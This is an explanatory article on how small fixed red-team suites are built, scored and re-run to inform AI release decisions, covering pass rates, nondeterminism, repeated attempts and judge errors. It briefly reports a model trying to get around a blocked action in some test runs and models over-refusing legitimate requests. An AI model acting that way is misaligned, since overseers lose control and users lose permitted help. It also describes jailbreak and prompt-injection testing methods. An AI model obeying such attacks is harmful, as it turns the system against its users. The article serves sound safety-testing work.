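# Small fixed red-team suites in release decisions: pass rates, re-runs after patches, and out-of-date results

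## What a fixed red-team suite is and how it is used to decide a release

A red-team suite is a set of test cases written to make an AI system break its safety rules. A case may be a single request that the system should refuse, or a scripted conversation that works towards such a request over several turns. Teams that release AI systems often keep a small suite, run it on each new version, and use the share of cases passed to help decide whether to release that version. The suite is "fixed" because the cases stay the same from one version to the next.

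A fixed red-team suite takes its cases from red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail, and borrows the reason for repeating them from regression testing, the software engineering practice of re-running old tests after every change.

### Open search and the fixed suite

NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes testing by outside specialists in child safety and elections, crowdworkers, thousands of members of the public at an organised event, and language models that generate attacks on other language models. Most of these testers can change course as they go, dropping approaches that fail and looking more closely at those that partly succeed. This produces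 a list of failures, but not a rate that can be compared with last month's, because the testers tried different things last month.

Because a fixed suite does not adapt, its results can be compared. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, makes a similar distinction between safety benchmarking and red-teaming. Benchmarks make it easy to compare several models on common data, while red-teaming takes far more human effort but can uncover kinds of harm for which no dataset yet exists. By that division, a fixed red-team suite belongs with the benchmarks because it measures harms its writers already had in mind, even though every case in it looks like an attack and may have begun as one.

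The two kinds of result can differ greatly. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public set of requests that a model should refuse. Both models refused more than 95% of them. The researchers then altered the prompts in search of counterexamples, and among the 1,836 altered prompts their automated classifiers flagged 312 candidate changes from refusal to compliance. A person still has to confirm that each candidate is a failure, and a deliberate search for failures can't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter them. But even allowing for many false alarms, the high score on the original prompts was a poor guide to how the models would respond to similar ones.

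Developers can test one release with both earlier attacks and new red-teaming. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI re-tested it on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

### The parts of a suite

A *case* is one test in the suite. It consists of an input or scripted conversation, the conditions for running it, and the criteria for a pass. An *attempt* is one run of one case. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same case can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Teams use different terms, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, calls a case a "task" and an attempt a "trial".

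The *system under test* is everything that shapes the answer: the model's weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation), any tools the model can use, the filters around it, and the settings. The suite tests this whole system, not just the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that two applications built on the same model may be open to very different attacks. For a release, a version is one particular state of the system, so a team that rewrites the system prompt has made a new version even if it leaves the weights alone.

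The *judge*, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether an answer passes. A rule is enough when a failing answer contains an exact string, such as a protected email address. When the harm depends on the answer's meaning, teams use a person or a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model judges were good enough for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where only experts could assess the answers accurately.

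The *pass rate* is the share of cases, or of attempts, in which the system behaved safely, and anyone reporting a pass rate has to specify which. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attack worked. With one attempt per case and a judge that returns only "pass" or "fail", the two rates add up to 100%, so a version that passes 36 of 40 cases has a pass rate of 90% and an attack success rate of 10%. With several attempts per case, the pass rate over cases depends on how the team combines the results of those attempts, and the two rates may not add up to 100%.

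### Why teams fix the suite and keep it small

The main argument for a fixed suite is that it lets you compare versions of a system. If versions A and B face different cases, a difference between their pass rates may come from the cases rather than the systems. Using the same cases for both rules out that explanation, provided the conditions and the judge also stay the same.

A fixed suite also takes little effort to re-run, because once somebody has written a case and its pass condition, running it again takes only machine time and some checking. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, gives rough durations of a few days for light automated tests and up to several weeks for extensive manual work, including full expert red-teaming. Much of that automated testing measures what models can do rather than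 how well they refuse, so the durations are only a guide for a safety suite. In both kinds of testing, though, human work takes the most time.

A fixed suite is also used to check whether old failures have returned. A red-team report describes the system as it was when tested, so it cannot show whether a fix survived the next change. Braintrust's *LLM red teaming* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who, while tidying a system prompt, deletes an instruction without knowing that a colleague had added it to stop a particular attack. If that attack is in the suite, the next run may catch the mistake. Braintrust sells software for running such tests and has an interest in showing that they are needed, but the example is plausible regardless.

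The expense that makes it attractive to reuse a suite also keeps suites small. Good cases often come from experts, whose time is scarce. The AI Security Institute notes that its expert red-teaming often covers fewer areas than its automated tests and usually tries each scenario only once. Cases for agents, which use tools to carry out jobs over many steps, need a working environment as well as a prompt, and each attempt may involve a long chain of model calls. Human review adds expense every time the suite runs. Anthropic treats human judgment as the gold standard for scoring but describes it as expensive and slow.

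Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and warns teams against waiting until they have hundreds, because early changes to an agent tend to have large, obvious effects that a small sample will show. More mature systems may need larger and harder sets to detect smaller effects. A team that starts with 40 cases can easily still be using them two years later, when the differences between versions have become slight and the original reason for a small suite no longer applies.

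Automation can partly solve this problem. In a process Anthropic described in 2024, experts define a threat, probe for it by hand and standardise the inputs that proved useful, then have a language model write hundreds or thousands of variations. This produces many more inputs with little extra work. It adds fewer new ideas to the suite, since a thousand rewordings of one attack still test the same attack, and every answer still needs a trusted judge.

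### From software tests to language models

Regression testing is much older than language models. Programmers learned early that fixing one defect often creates another, sometimes in a distant part of the program. Their standard defence was to write a test for each defect they found, keep it, and rerun the whole collection after each later change. Running every test took a lot of resources, so engineers also developed methods for choosing a subset or running the most informative tests first. In a red-team suite, a *regression* is a case that passed on the old version and fails on the new one.

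The habit moved to language models when companies began building products on models that somebody else updated. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied how such updates affected the simple task of labelling online comments as toxic or not. They took five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, and treated each of the ten pairs as a possible update. They ran four differently worded prompts on 1,000 general comments and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons. In 87.9% of the comparisons where overall accuracy rose, at least one previously correct answer became wrong. One update raised a prompt's accuracy on the general comments by 7.7 percentage points, but 1.8% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

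"At least one" is a low threshold in a set of 174 items, and even lower in one of 1,000. Replacing a whole model is also a bigger change than most patches, and none of the inputs was an attack designed to defeat a safeguard. Still, a red-team suite's total score can also improve while some items that used to pass start to fail.

Ma and colleagues concluded that the software notion of a regression test needed changing. In conventional software, one broken test normally points to a bug. In their data, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong after an update, too many to treat each one as an alarm. These were not all borderline items, since in 63.8% of the regressions the model gave the same answer all 20 times it was sampled. The researchers proposed setting thresholds for meaningful groups of inputs, such as toxic comments about code, rather than for single items or the whole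 dataset.

That advice doesn't fit a red-team suite well. One mislabelled comment among a thousand matters little, but a team may have put a case in its suite because a single failure would be serious. Braintrust therefore recommends that one exposed credential should block a release regardless of the average, and reserves thresholds for less serious matters. Pass rates for small groups also shift sharply. If 40 cases are divided into eight groups of five, one changed answer moves a group's pass rate by 20 percentage points. Small safety suites therefore tend to follow the older software practice of making each case count, even though the systems they test give much less stable individual answers than a program does.

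### The cycle from full run to decision

A team usually begins with a *full run*, which tests one version of the model on every case in the suite under one set of conditions. The team then compares the results with its *release gate*, a rule fixed in advance that specifies which test results block a release. A gate can also apply before internal use. OpenAI required a blocking evaluation of GPT-6 Astra's alignment, broadly the model's tendency to act as its developers intend, before using the model internally.

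If the gate blocks the version, the team examines the failures and makes a *patch*, which is any change intended to remove a failure, such as retraining the model, writing a new system prompt or altering a filter. The team then tests the new version and may release it, patch again, or accept the remaining risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues call these repeated rounds "break-fix cycles" and used them on Microsoft's Phi-3 language models. They caution that a fix may introduce new risks. The cycle can also delay a launch. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections.

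By the second round of testing, the team has a nearly complete set of passes, the release date is close, and only the failed cases worry anyone. The team can save time with a *partial re-test*, a run of only some cases on the new version. Braintrust suggests running a subset for quick feedback while engineers are still working on a change, and requires the full set to pass before the change goes live. Teams that skip the full run have gaps in their results for the new version. They may fill a gap with a *carried-forward result*, a result from an earlier version shown for a later version on which the case was not run.

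Records also go out of date after release. The AI Security Institute describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system and considers the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. A result becomes a *stale record* when it no longer describes the system, test or threat it is cited for. For instance, the system may have gained a new tool since the run, or attackers may have found a method that the suite does not contain.

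### The example of the forty cases

Consider an invented team with a fixed suite of 40 cases. It runs every case once on version A of its system. Version A passes 36 and fails 4, a pass rate of 90%. The team makes a patch aimed at the four failures, and the patched system becomes version B. With little time left, the team runs only those four cases on version B, again with one attempt each. Three pass and one fails. If the 36 original passes are numbered 1 to 36, the results look like this:

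| Cases | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–36 | passed | not run |
| 37–39 | failed | passed |
| 40 | failed | failed |

The team now has to report the red-team result on a single line of the release form. Somebody adds the 36 earlier passes to the 3 new ones and proposes "39 of 40", or 97.5%, for version B. All 39 passes took place, but 36 of them belong to version A, and the team is deciding whether to release version B. The team needs to work out what "39 of 40" would measure and whether it may put that figure on the form.

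## Choosing the cases and fixing the test conditions

A team can compare passes from two versions of a system only if both versions took the same test. Rewording a prompt or replacing the judge changes the test, so earlier passes are no longer comparable with new ones. The team therefore has to describe each case in enough detail for someone outside the team to repeat it, and record the conditions of every run. It also has to explain how it chose the cases, because the same system can score very differently on two sets of attacks.

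### Writing a case down

Suppose the invented team runs a customer-service assistant for an online shop. Its entry for case 12 might look like this:

| Part of the case | Entry for case 12 |
|---|---|
| Exact input | The customer's last message, word for word: a request for the delivery address on another customer's order |
| Conversation and environment | Two earlier turns, including the assistant's replies; a test database with two fictional customers; a working order-lookup tool |
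| Expected safe behaviour | The assistant reveals no part of the address and does not open the other customer's order; it may offer other help |
| Severity | High, because a failure exposes personal data |
| Origin | A tester found the failure by hand on a version earlier than A |
| Date | 3 March 2026, with no changes since |

In a scripted conversation, the team has to decide where the assistant's earlier replies come from. If each version writes its own, the conversations start to differ after the first turn. Fixed replies keep the test constant, but they make a version continue a conversation it might never have had. Before each attempt by an agent, the team has to restore the files, web pages and accounts the agent can access, because an earlier attempt may have changed them.

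"The model refuses" is usually too imprecise a pass condition. An assistant can open with a refusal and then provide what was asked for anyway, or it can help safely without refusing. For many of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, a pass means that neither the answer nor the model's actions broke OpenAI's policies.

The team should set each case's severity before the first run, because once a failed case threatens a release date, people have a motive to call it minor. The origin entry should include the person or model that wrote the case, the version that author was attacking, and whether anyone has since used the case for training.

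### Recording the conditions of a run

Changing only the system prompt can greatly change a test result. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models against three kinds of attack. They kept each attack fixed and gave the model one of five ordinary system prompts describing a personality, such as a conscientious one. One of these prompts raised the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. For another model under a different attack, the rate fell from 54% to as low as 2%. In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one personality prompt made the attack more successful.

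A team can't correct for a changed system prompt afterwards, because the effect depends on the attack. The same prompt added 56 percentage points under one attack on Llama-2-7B, 4 under the second and none under the third. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the effect in current products may be smaller, but a team can't check this if it hasn't kept the system prompt.

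*Frontier Lag* offers a starting list of what to record. *Frontier Lag* (2026) sets out a reporting checklist for evaluations of AI models, and the conditions it covers include the model snapshot, the date, the reasoning mode, the tools, the software around the model, the prompting and the sampling settings. A red-team suite also needs entries for the filters and the judge:

| Condition | What to record |
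|---|---|
| Model identifier | The exact dated version, since a product name may cover several |
| System prompt | The full text |
| Tools | Each tool available to the model, and its permissions |
| Filters | Which filters were on, with their versions and thresholds |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (the amount of randomness in the choice of words), length limit, reasoning effort and number of attempts |
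| Judge | The person or model, the version, and the scoring instructions |
| Suite and date | The version of the case texts, and the day of the run |

Even when used carefully, a product name can mislead because it may cover more than one version of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model family's safety report, applies the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" to two versions in use at the same time, a new one in ChatGPT and the July version in the coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI distinguishes them by month. It also ran the safety tests at the lowest available reasoning setting, where most use takes place, and the capability tests at the highest. Repeating the safety tests at the highest setting would test a different system.

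The test can also change. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of runs. Less than three weeks later, it reported 7.3% for the same model on a slightly updated version of the test. Chance may explain part of the difference, but a reader who didn't know about the update might conclude that the model had got worse. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration. A written list of settings makes such mistakes easier to catch.

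*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, allows developers to describe shared settings once and call them the standard condition. A team can do the same for its suite and note exceptions case by case, rather than copying the whole list into all 40 cases.

### The model alone or the whole system

Teams can run a suite with the safeguards around the model on or off. OpenAI ran its fixed jailbreak set without its classifiers and other production safeguards to measure the model's own resistance to jailbreaks. When it re-tested jailbreaks from earlier periods, it tested the model and safeguards together.

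A release decision is about the system people will use, so the release gate should normally use results with the filters on. The invented team runs its 40 cases this way. A second run on the model alone shows how much the results depend on the filters. If case 12 passes only because a filter deletes the address from the answer, loosening that filter will bring the failure back.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report what a model can do before any safety measures, including refusal training, as well as how it behaves afterwards. In their case study, GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o1, both scored between 70% and 75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge score indicates how much is at stake if the safeguards fail, which a pass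 rate can't show.

### Past failures or likely attacks

Past failures are the easiest cases to collect. They actually happened, and old attacks often still work. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public competition to attack an AI email assistant by planting instructions in the messages it read. The researchers later replayed these attacks, unchanged, on models that were not part of the competition. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22% against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. In other published tests of agents, attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore look almost immune or quite easy to fool, depending on the choice of attacks.

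Past failures cluster wherever testers happened to look. The team can instead list the kinds of attack it expects, estimate how common each will be, and choose cases in proportion. The pass rate then comes closer to an average over expected attacks. The estimates may be poor, though, and a sample of 40 will contain few examples of rare attacks, including those that would do the most damage. A small suite can include both past failures and cases chosen in proportion if the team labels them by origin and reports the two groups separately.

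### OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set

OpenAI built its test set for GPT-6 Astra by instructing attacker models (AI systems trained or prompted to break other systems) to jailbreak earlier GPT models. It kept a fixed selection of challenging prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets to reflect the uncertainty from testing a limited number of prompts.

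| Model | Biology, high risk | Biology, severe | Violence, moderate | Violence, severe | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5 (8.3–14.9) | 12.1 (8.8–15.5) | 22.3 (18.1–26.5) | 38.0 (33.1–43.0) | 57.0 (51.9–62.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8 (3.6–8.1) | 10.3 (7.4–13.5) | 21.6 (17.6–25.7) | 48.3 (43.2–53.3) | 59.0 (53.9–64.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3 (95.6–98.7) | 98.2 (96.8–99.5) | 94.7 (92.5–96.8) | 98.3 (96.9–99.5) | 91.5 (88.4–94.4) |
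| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8 (81.8–88.9) | 81.3 (77.0–84.9) | 89.5 (86.0–92.2) | 90.5 (87.1–93.1) | 79.8 (75.4–83.5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8 (69.1–77.9) | 73.0 (68.3–77.2) | 77.0 (72.5–81.0) | 89.3 (85.7–92.0) | 87.5 (83.8–90.5) |

The widths of the intervals suggest that each category has a few hundred prompts, which is probably several times as many as the invented team's whole suite. Astra's interval is far above those of the two older models in every category.

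Splitting the results by subject and severity shows differences that an average would hide. GPT-5.6 Sol's five figures average 29%, but the figure is 5.8% for high-risk biology and 59.0% for cybersecurity. Even with only 40 cases, a team can use the severity labels to identify the most serious failures.

The held-out attacker guards against a different mistake, which is testing a model only on attacks it was trained on. A high score on those attacks may show only that the model has learned them. OpenAI reports the two halves of each category together, but the combined failure rate gives a minimum score for the held-out half. Astra failed on 8.5% of the cyber prompts, so even if all those failures fell in the held-out half, it would still have refused 83% of that half. Its resistance clearly extended beyond the attacker that had supplied its training data.

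A small team can hold some cases back by giving them to a colleague who doesn't work on patches and who reports only the totals to the developers. It should hold back whole families of attack, because a patch for the visible cases will probably also fix hidden cases that only reword them. Holding cases back makes debugging harder, and a case stops being hidden once the developers have read it. The invented team holds nothing back, so its developers can read all 40 cases, and the suite will become less informative sooner with repeated use than if some were hidden.

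### Why a set made from old failures flatters the new model

Building a suite from one model's failures biases comparisons against that model. For example, two equally robust models, one old and one new, might each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 attacks, with only 10 attacks defeating both. Both score 90% on the full set, but on a suite built from the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%. In practice the old model would pass a few of these cases on a second run, since some of its failures were due to chance, and the bias shrinks as the two models' weaknesses overlap more. But the comparison still favours the new model.

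Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect on ordinary tests of language understanding. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions, then tested all the models on what remained. Filtering with a strong model lowered almost every model's scores. On one dataset where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after the strongest filtering. Nearly every model also dropped several places in the ranking on questions it had been used to filter, and none rose.

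Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern in questions people wrote to defeat a particular model, but they had only two such target models. They didn't test safety refusals, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. The filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. A suite built from failures may likewise collect cases where the judge, rather than the system, was wrong.

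OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its system card, saying that the older models' low refusal rates are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. *Path to Astra*, published two days earlier, gave the cyber figures, 91.5% against 59%, without that explanation. Astra's 91.5% by itself shows that the model resists most of a set of attacks that often worked on its predecessors. The 32.5-point gap is harder to interpret, because an unknown part of it comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. Comparing the three GPT-6 models with one another is fairer, because the attacks were aimed at earlier models.

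In a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain of about 17 points supports the claim that Astra improved, but it is much smaller than the gain of more than 90 points on OpenAI's set of high-risk biology jailbreaks. The tests differ in several ways besides how their cases were selected, including the use of safeguards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selection.

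### Harmless requests that look harmful

A system that refused every request would pass all 40 of the invented team's cases. To catch this, a team also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. For case 12, this would be a customer asking for the delivery address on their own order. The team should report these results separately, because including them in the pass rate would let helpful answers offset unsafe ones.

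SecureBio's tests included benign requests. Astra allowed 95.3% of them, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to refuse harmless requests. Both results may be right, because OpenAI tested many subjects without system-level safeguards, while SecureBio tested biology with the safeguards on. OpenAI also warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse even legitimate requests.

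These requests matter most after a patch that makes a system more cautious. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its November 2026 models after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse, according to its safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A suite containing only attacks cannot distinguish a successful adjustment of that kind from an excessive one.

### Why a pass rate is not a rate of harm

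To estimate how often a system gives unsafe answers in use, a team needs to know how often people attack it as well as how often those attacks succeed. Suppose version A fails on 10% of attacks like those in the suite. Its pass rate on the suite is 90% whether one request in 10,000 is such an attack or one in 100, but users will receive one unsafe answer per 100,000 requests in the first situation and one per 1,000 in the second.

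OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains both kinds of measurement. On a set of difficult conversations, built around cases that earlier models handled badly, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on sexual content 5.2% of the time. OpenAI also took a broad sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used automatic labels to count violations. The estimated rate for sexual content in this sample was about 0.07%, roughly a seventieth of the rate on the difficult set, and the estimate for harassment was 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies.

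A low failure rate in ordinary traffic is little reassurance about rare, severe attacks, because one person with a reliable way to get dangerous biological advice could do great damage without noticeably changing that rate. An attacker can also keep trying after a refusal, while the hypothetical team tried each case only once.

Suppose the team followed Anthropic's advice to draw cases from real failures, and took all 40 from failures of versions before A. It could then write on the release form that version A, with its filters on, withstood 36 of 40 attacks that had defeated earlier versions, with each attack tried once. It would be wrong to write that version A is safe 90% of the time.

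## Scoring a case: repeated attempts and mistakes by the judge

Version A might pass 35 or 38 cases instead of 36 if the invented team ran it again on the same 40, because the verdict on a case can change between attempts. Each case has a *failure probability*, p, which is the share of attempts that would fail if the team could repeat the case indefinitely under the same conditions. If p is 30% for case 12, a single attempt will pass 70% of the time.

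Version A would score 36 if four cases always failed and the rest never did, but 36 is also a likely score if every case had a 10% chance of failing. A second run would show the same four failures in the first situation, whereas in the second it would probably show a similar number of failures, but mostly in different cases.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often refusals change by putting 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each. The runs used four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting numbers for the software's random choices). A judge model labelled each answer a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Some requests only moved between refusal and partial compliance, so when Larsen counted partial compliance as safe, the average share of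 requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Larsen tested small models with plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so the percentages may not apply to a current product. But Larsen also found that requests with higher compliance rates tended to be less stable. A suite built from past failures may therefore contain more unstable cases than a random set of harmful requests.

### Where the variation comes from

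Sampling is the most familiar source of variation between repeated attempts. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities.

Tools add variation of their own. A search may return different pages, or a request to another service may time out. Restoring the test environment before each attempt removes only the variation that the team controls.

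Some tests also use a second model to play the user. In OpenAI's tests of conversations about mental health, the simulated user's messages depend on the tested model's replies, so two attempts at one case can produce quite different conversations.

### Why setting the temperature to zero does not settle it

Repeated attempts often give different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

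The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. That size depends on how busy the server is, which a tester usually can't control. Most of the differences are too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks. The rest of the answer can then diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out.

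Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers by using software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. In a separate speed test, the faster of its two versions took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. A team that reaches its model through another company's service may not be able to use this software.

A change in an answer's wording often does not change the verdict. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes re-runs at temperature zero in which only 12% to 58% of answers matched the earlier ones exactly, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. The changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the overall rates barely moved. In a suite of 40 cases, roughly zero to two verdicts would change per re-run at those rates. This would hardly affect the total, but it could change the release decision if a single severe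 failure blocks the release.

Some of these changes may be scoring mistakes. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested three small models at temperature zero under different batch conditions. A human reviewer examined 63 apparent changes in behaviour and confirmed only 17, which implied that behaviour had changed in about 0.16% of all answers. Many of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scoring had misread.

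Even if a temperature-zero test were perfectly repeatable, it would cover only one of the many answers that users might receive from a product running at a higher temperature. A case that fails 10% of the time in the product might pass every attempt at temperature zero. In Larsen's tests, repeated answers from Llama 3.1 8B received differing labels for 5.1% of requests at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature 1. The team should therefore test at the settings it plans to use in the released product and try each case several times.

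### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose a case has failure probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt is safe is 1 − p, so the chance that all k attempts are safe is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With p = 2% and k = 15, this is 1 − 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or about 26%.

| Failure probability per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 15 attempts | 50 attempts |
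|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 9.6% | 26.1% | 63.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 41.0% | 79.4% | 99.5% |

The formula also shows that a run of passes proves little. A case with a p of 2% will pass 15 attempts in a row 74% of the time. The team would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

The formula applies to one case at a time. Using a whole suite's average p usually gives too high an answer, because repeated failures tend to fall on the same weak cases. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, a study of safety in many languages, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tried ten standard jailbreak texts on each of 200 harmful requests. Against Llama 3.1 8B, 19.2% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance, about 88% of the requests would have succeeded at least once in ten attempts, but only 60% did.

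OpenAI reports a result of this kind for GPT-6 Astra and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, used 1,810 curated attacks on agents that were writing code, operating a computer or using other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged across the harmful behaviours tested, was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

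If every behaviour had the same p, Sol's figure would correspond to about 2% per attempt and Astra's to about 0.6%. But Sol would also score 27% if 27% of the behaviours always failed and the others never did. An attacker gains from trying again only if the failures are random. OpenAI's chart also shows the rates for 1 and 10 attempts, which help to separate these possibilities. A rate that keeps climbing with more attempts suggests random failures rather than a fixed set of behaviours that always fail, which would keep the rate flat.

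In OpenAI's own automated prompt injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, averaged over single queries. At a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt, the chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts would be at most about 3.1%. The extra attempts therefore can't fully explain Gray Swan's figure of 8.5%, so the two tests must also have differed in difficulty.

### Three ways to score repeated attempts

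A team that makes several attempts at each case needs a rule for combining the results. A case can pass if at least one attempt is safe ("passes once") or only if all of them are ("passes every time"). The team can also report the *share of attempts* that were safe instead of a pass or fail. The table shows the result under each of these rules, and under a majority vote, for five attempts.

| Rule, with five attempts | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
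|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the case passes once | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96.9% |
| Chance that most attempts pass | over 99.9% | 99.1% | 50.0% |
| Chance that the case passes every time | 90.4% | 59.0% | 3.1% |
| Average share of safe attempts | 98% | 90% | 50% |

The "passes once" rule, which counts a case as passed if any attempt passes, makes sense for some tests of ability. If a program can check five attempts at a coding problem and keep the one that works, the four bad ones may not matter. But in a safety test, a single bad attempt may cause harm. A case that fails half the time would almost always pass under this rule, and a team that re-runs a failed case until it passes is using the same rule without saying so.

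The "passes every time" rule suits attacks that someone can repeat. OpenAI uses it for jailbreak conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. The result depends heavily on n, so a pass rate under this rule means little unless n is known. With the same system, a case with a p of 10% passes 59% of the time with five attempts but only 21% with 15.

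The expected share of safe attempts does not change with k, which makes it easier to compare between runs. But it does not show how the failures are spread across cases. Suppose the invented team makes five attempts at each of its 40 cases and 190 of the 200 attempts are safe, a share of 95%. The ten failures could be one each in ten cases, or all five attempts at two cases. Under "passes every time", the suite would score 30 of 40 in the first situation and 38 of 40 in the second.

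The result also depends on whether the unit scored is a message or a whole conversation. For its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the assistant's messages that follow its policies. By that measure, a conversation with 19 safe replies and one dangerous one scores 95%.

Larsen used majority voting as the standard for judging single attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, one attempt matched the majority label of all 20 attempts 92.5% of the time, and Larsen recommends one to ten attempts, depending on the temperature settings. That advice is sound for finding out how a model usually responds, but a majority label can hide the risk from repeated attempts. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies three times, the majority label is "refusal", even though an attacker would need fewer than seven tries on average to succeed.

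For a release decision, the most useful record is the number of failures and attempts for each case, such as "2 failures in 15 attempts". The team can calculate any of these scores from those counts later. It may reasonably require severe cases to pass every time before release, while allowing some failures in mild ones.

### False alarms, misses and disagreement between judges

These calculations all assume that the judge is right. But a judge can mark a safe answer as a failure (a *false alarm*) or an unsafe answer as a pass (a *miss*).

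Suppose a system never gives an unsafe answer, but the judge wrongly marks 3% of safe answers as unsafe. Over 40 cases with one attempt each, the chance of at least one reported failure is 1 − 0.97<sup>40</sup>, or about 70%. A gate that allowed no failures would block this system that often.

More attempts make this worse if a case must pass every time. With 15 attempts per case, each case has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm, so the perfect system would appear to fail about 15 of its 40 cases. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge that misreads a particular phrase will probably misread it each time, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer cases.

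Model judges can also label identical answers differently. Larsen looked at requests to which a model had given exactly the same answer five times at temperature zero. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such requests to Qwen 2.5 7B and 1 of 643 to Llama 3.1 8B. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

Different judges may draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. Neuwinger and colleagues had other models re-judge a sample of answers from their multilingual study, and measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*. Kappa compares how often two judges agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label:

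kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

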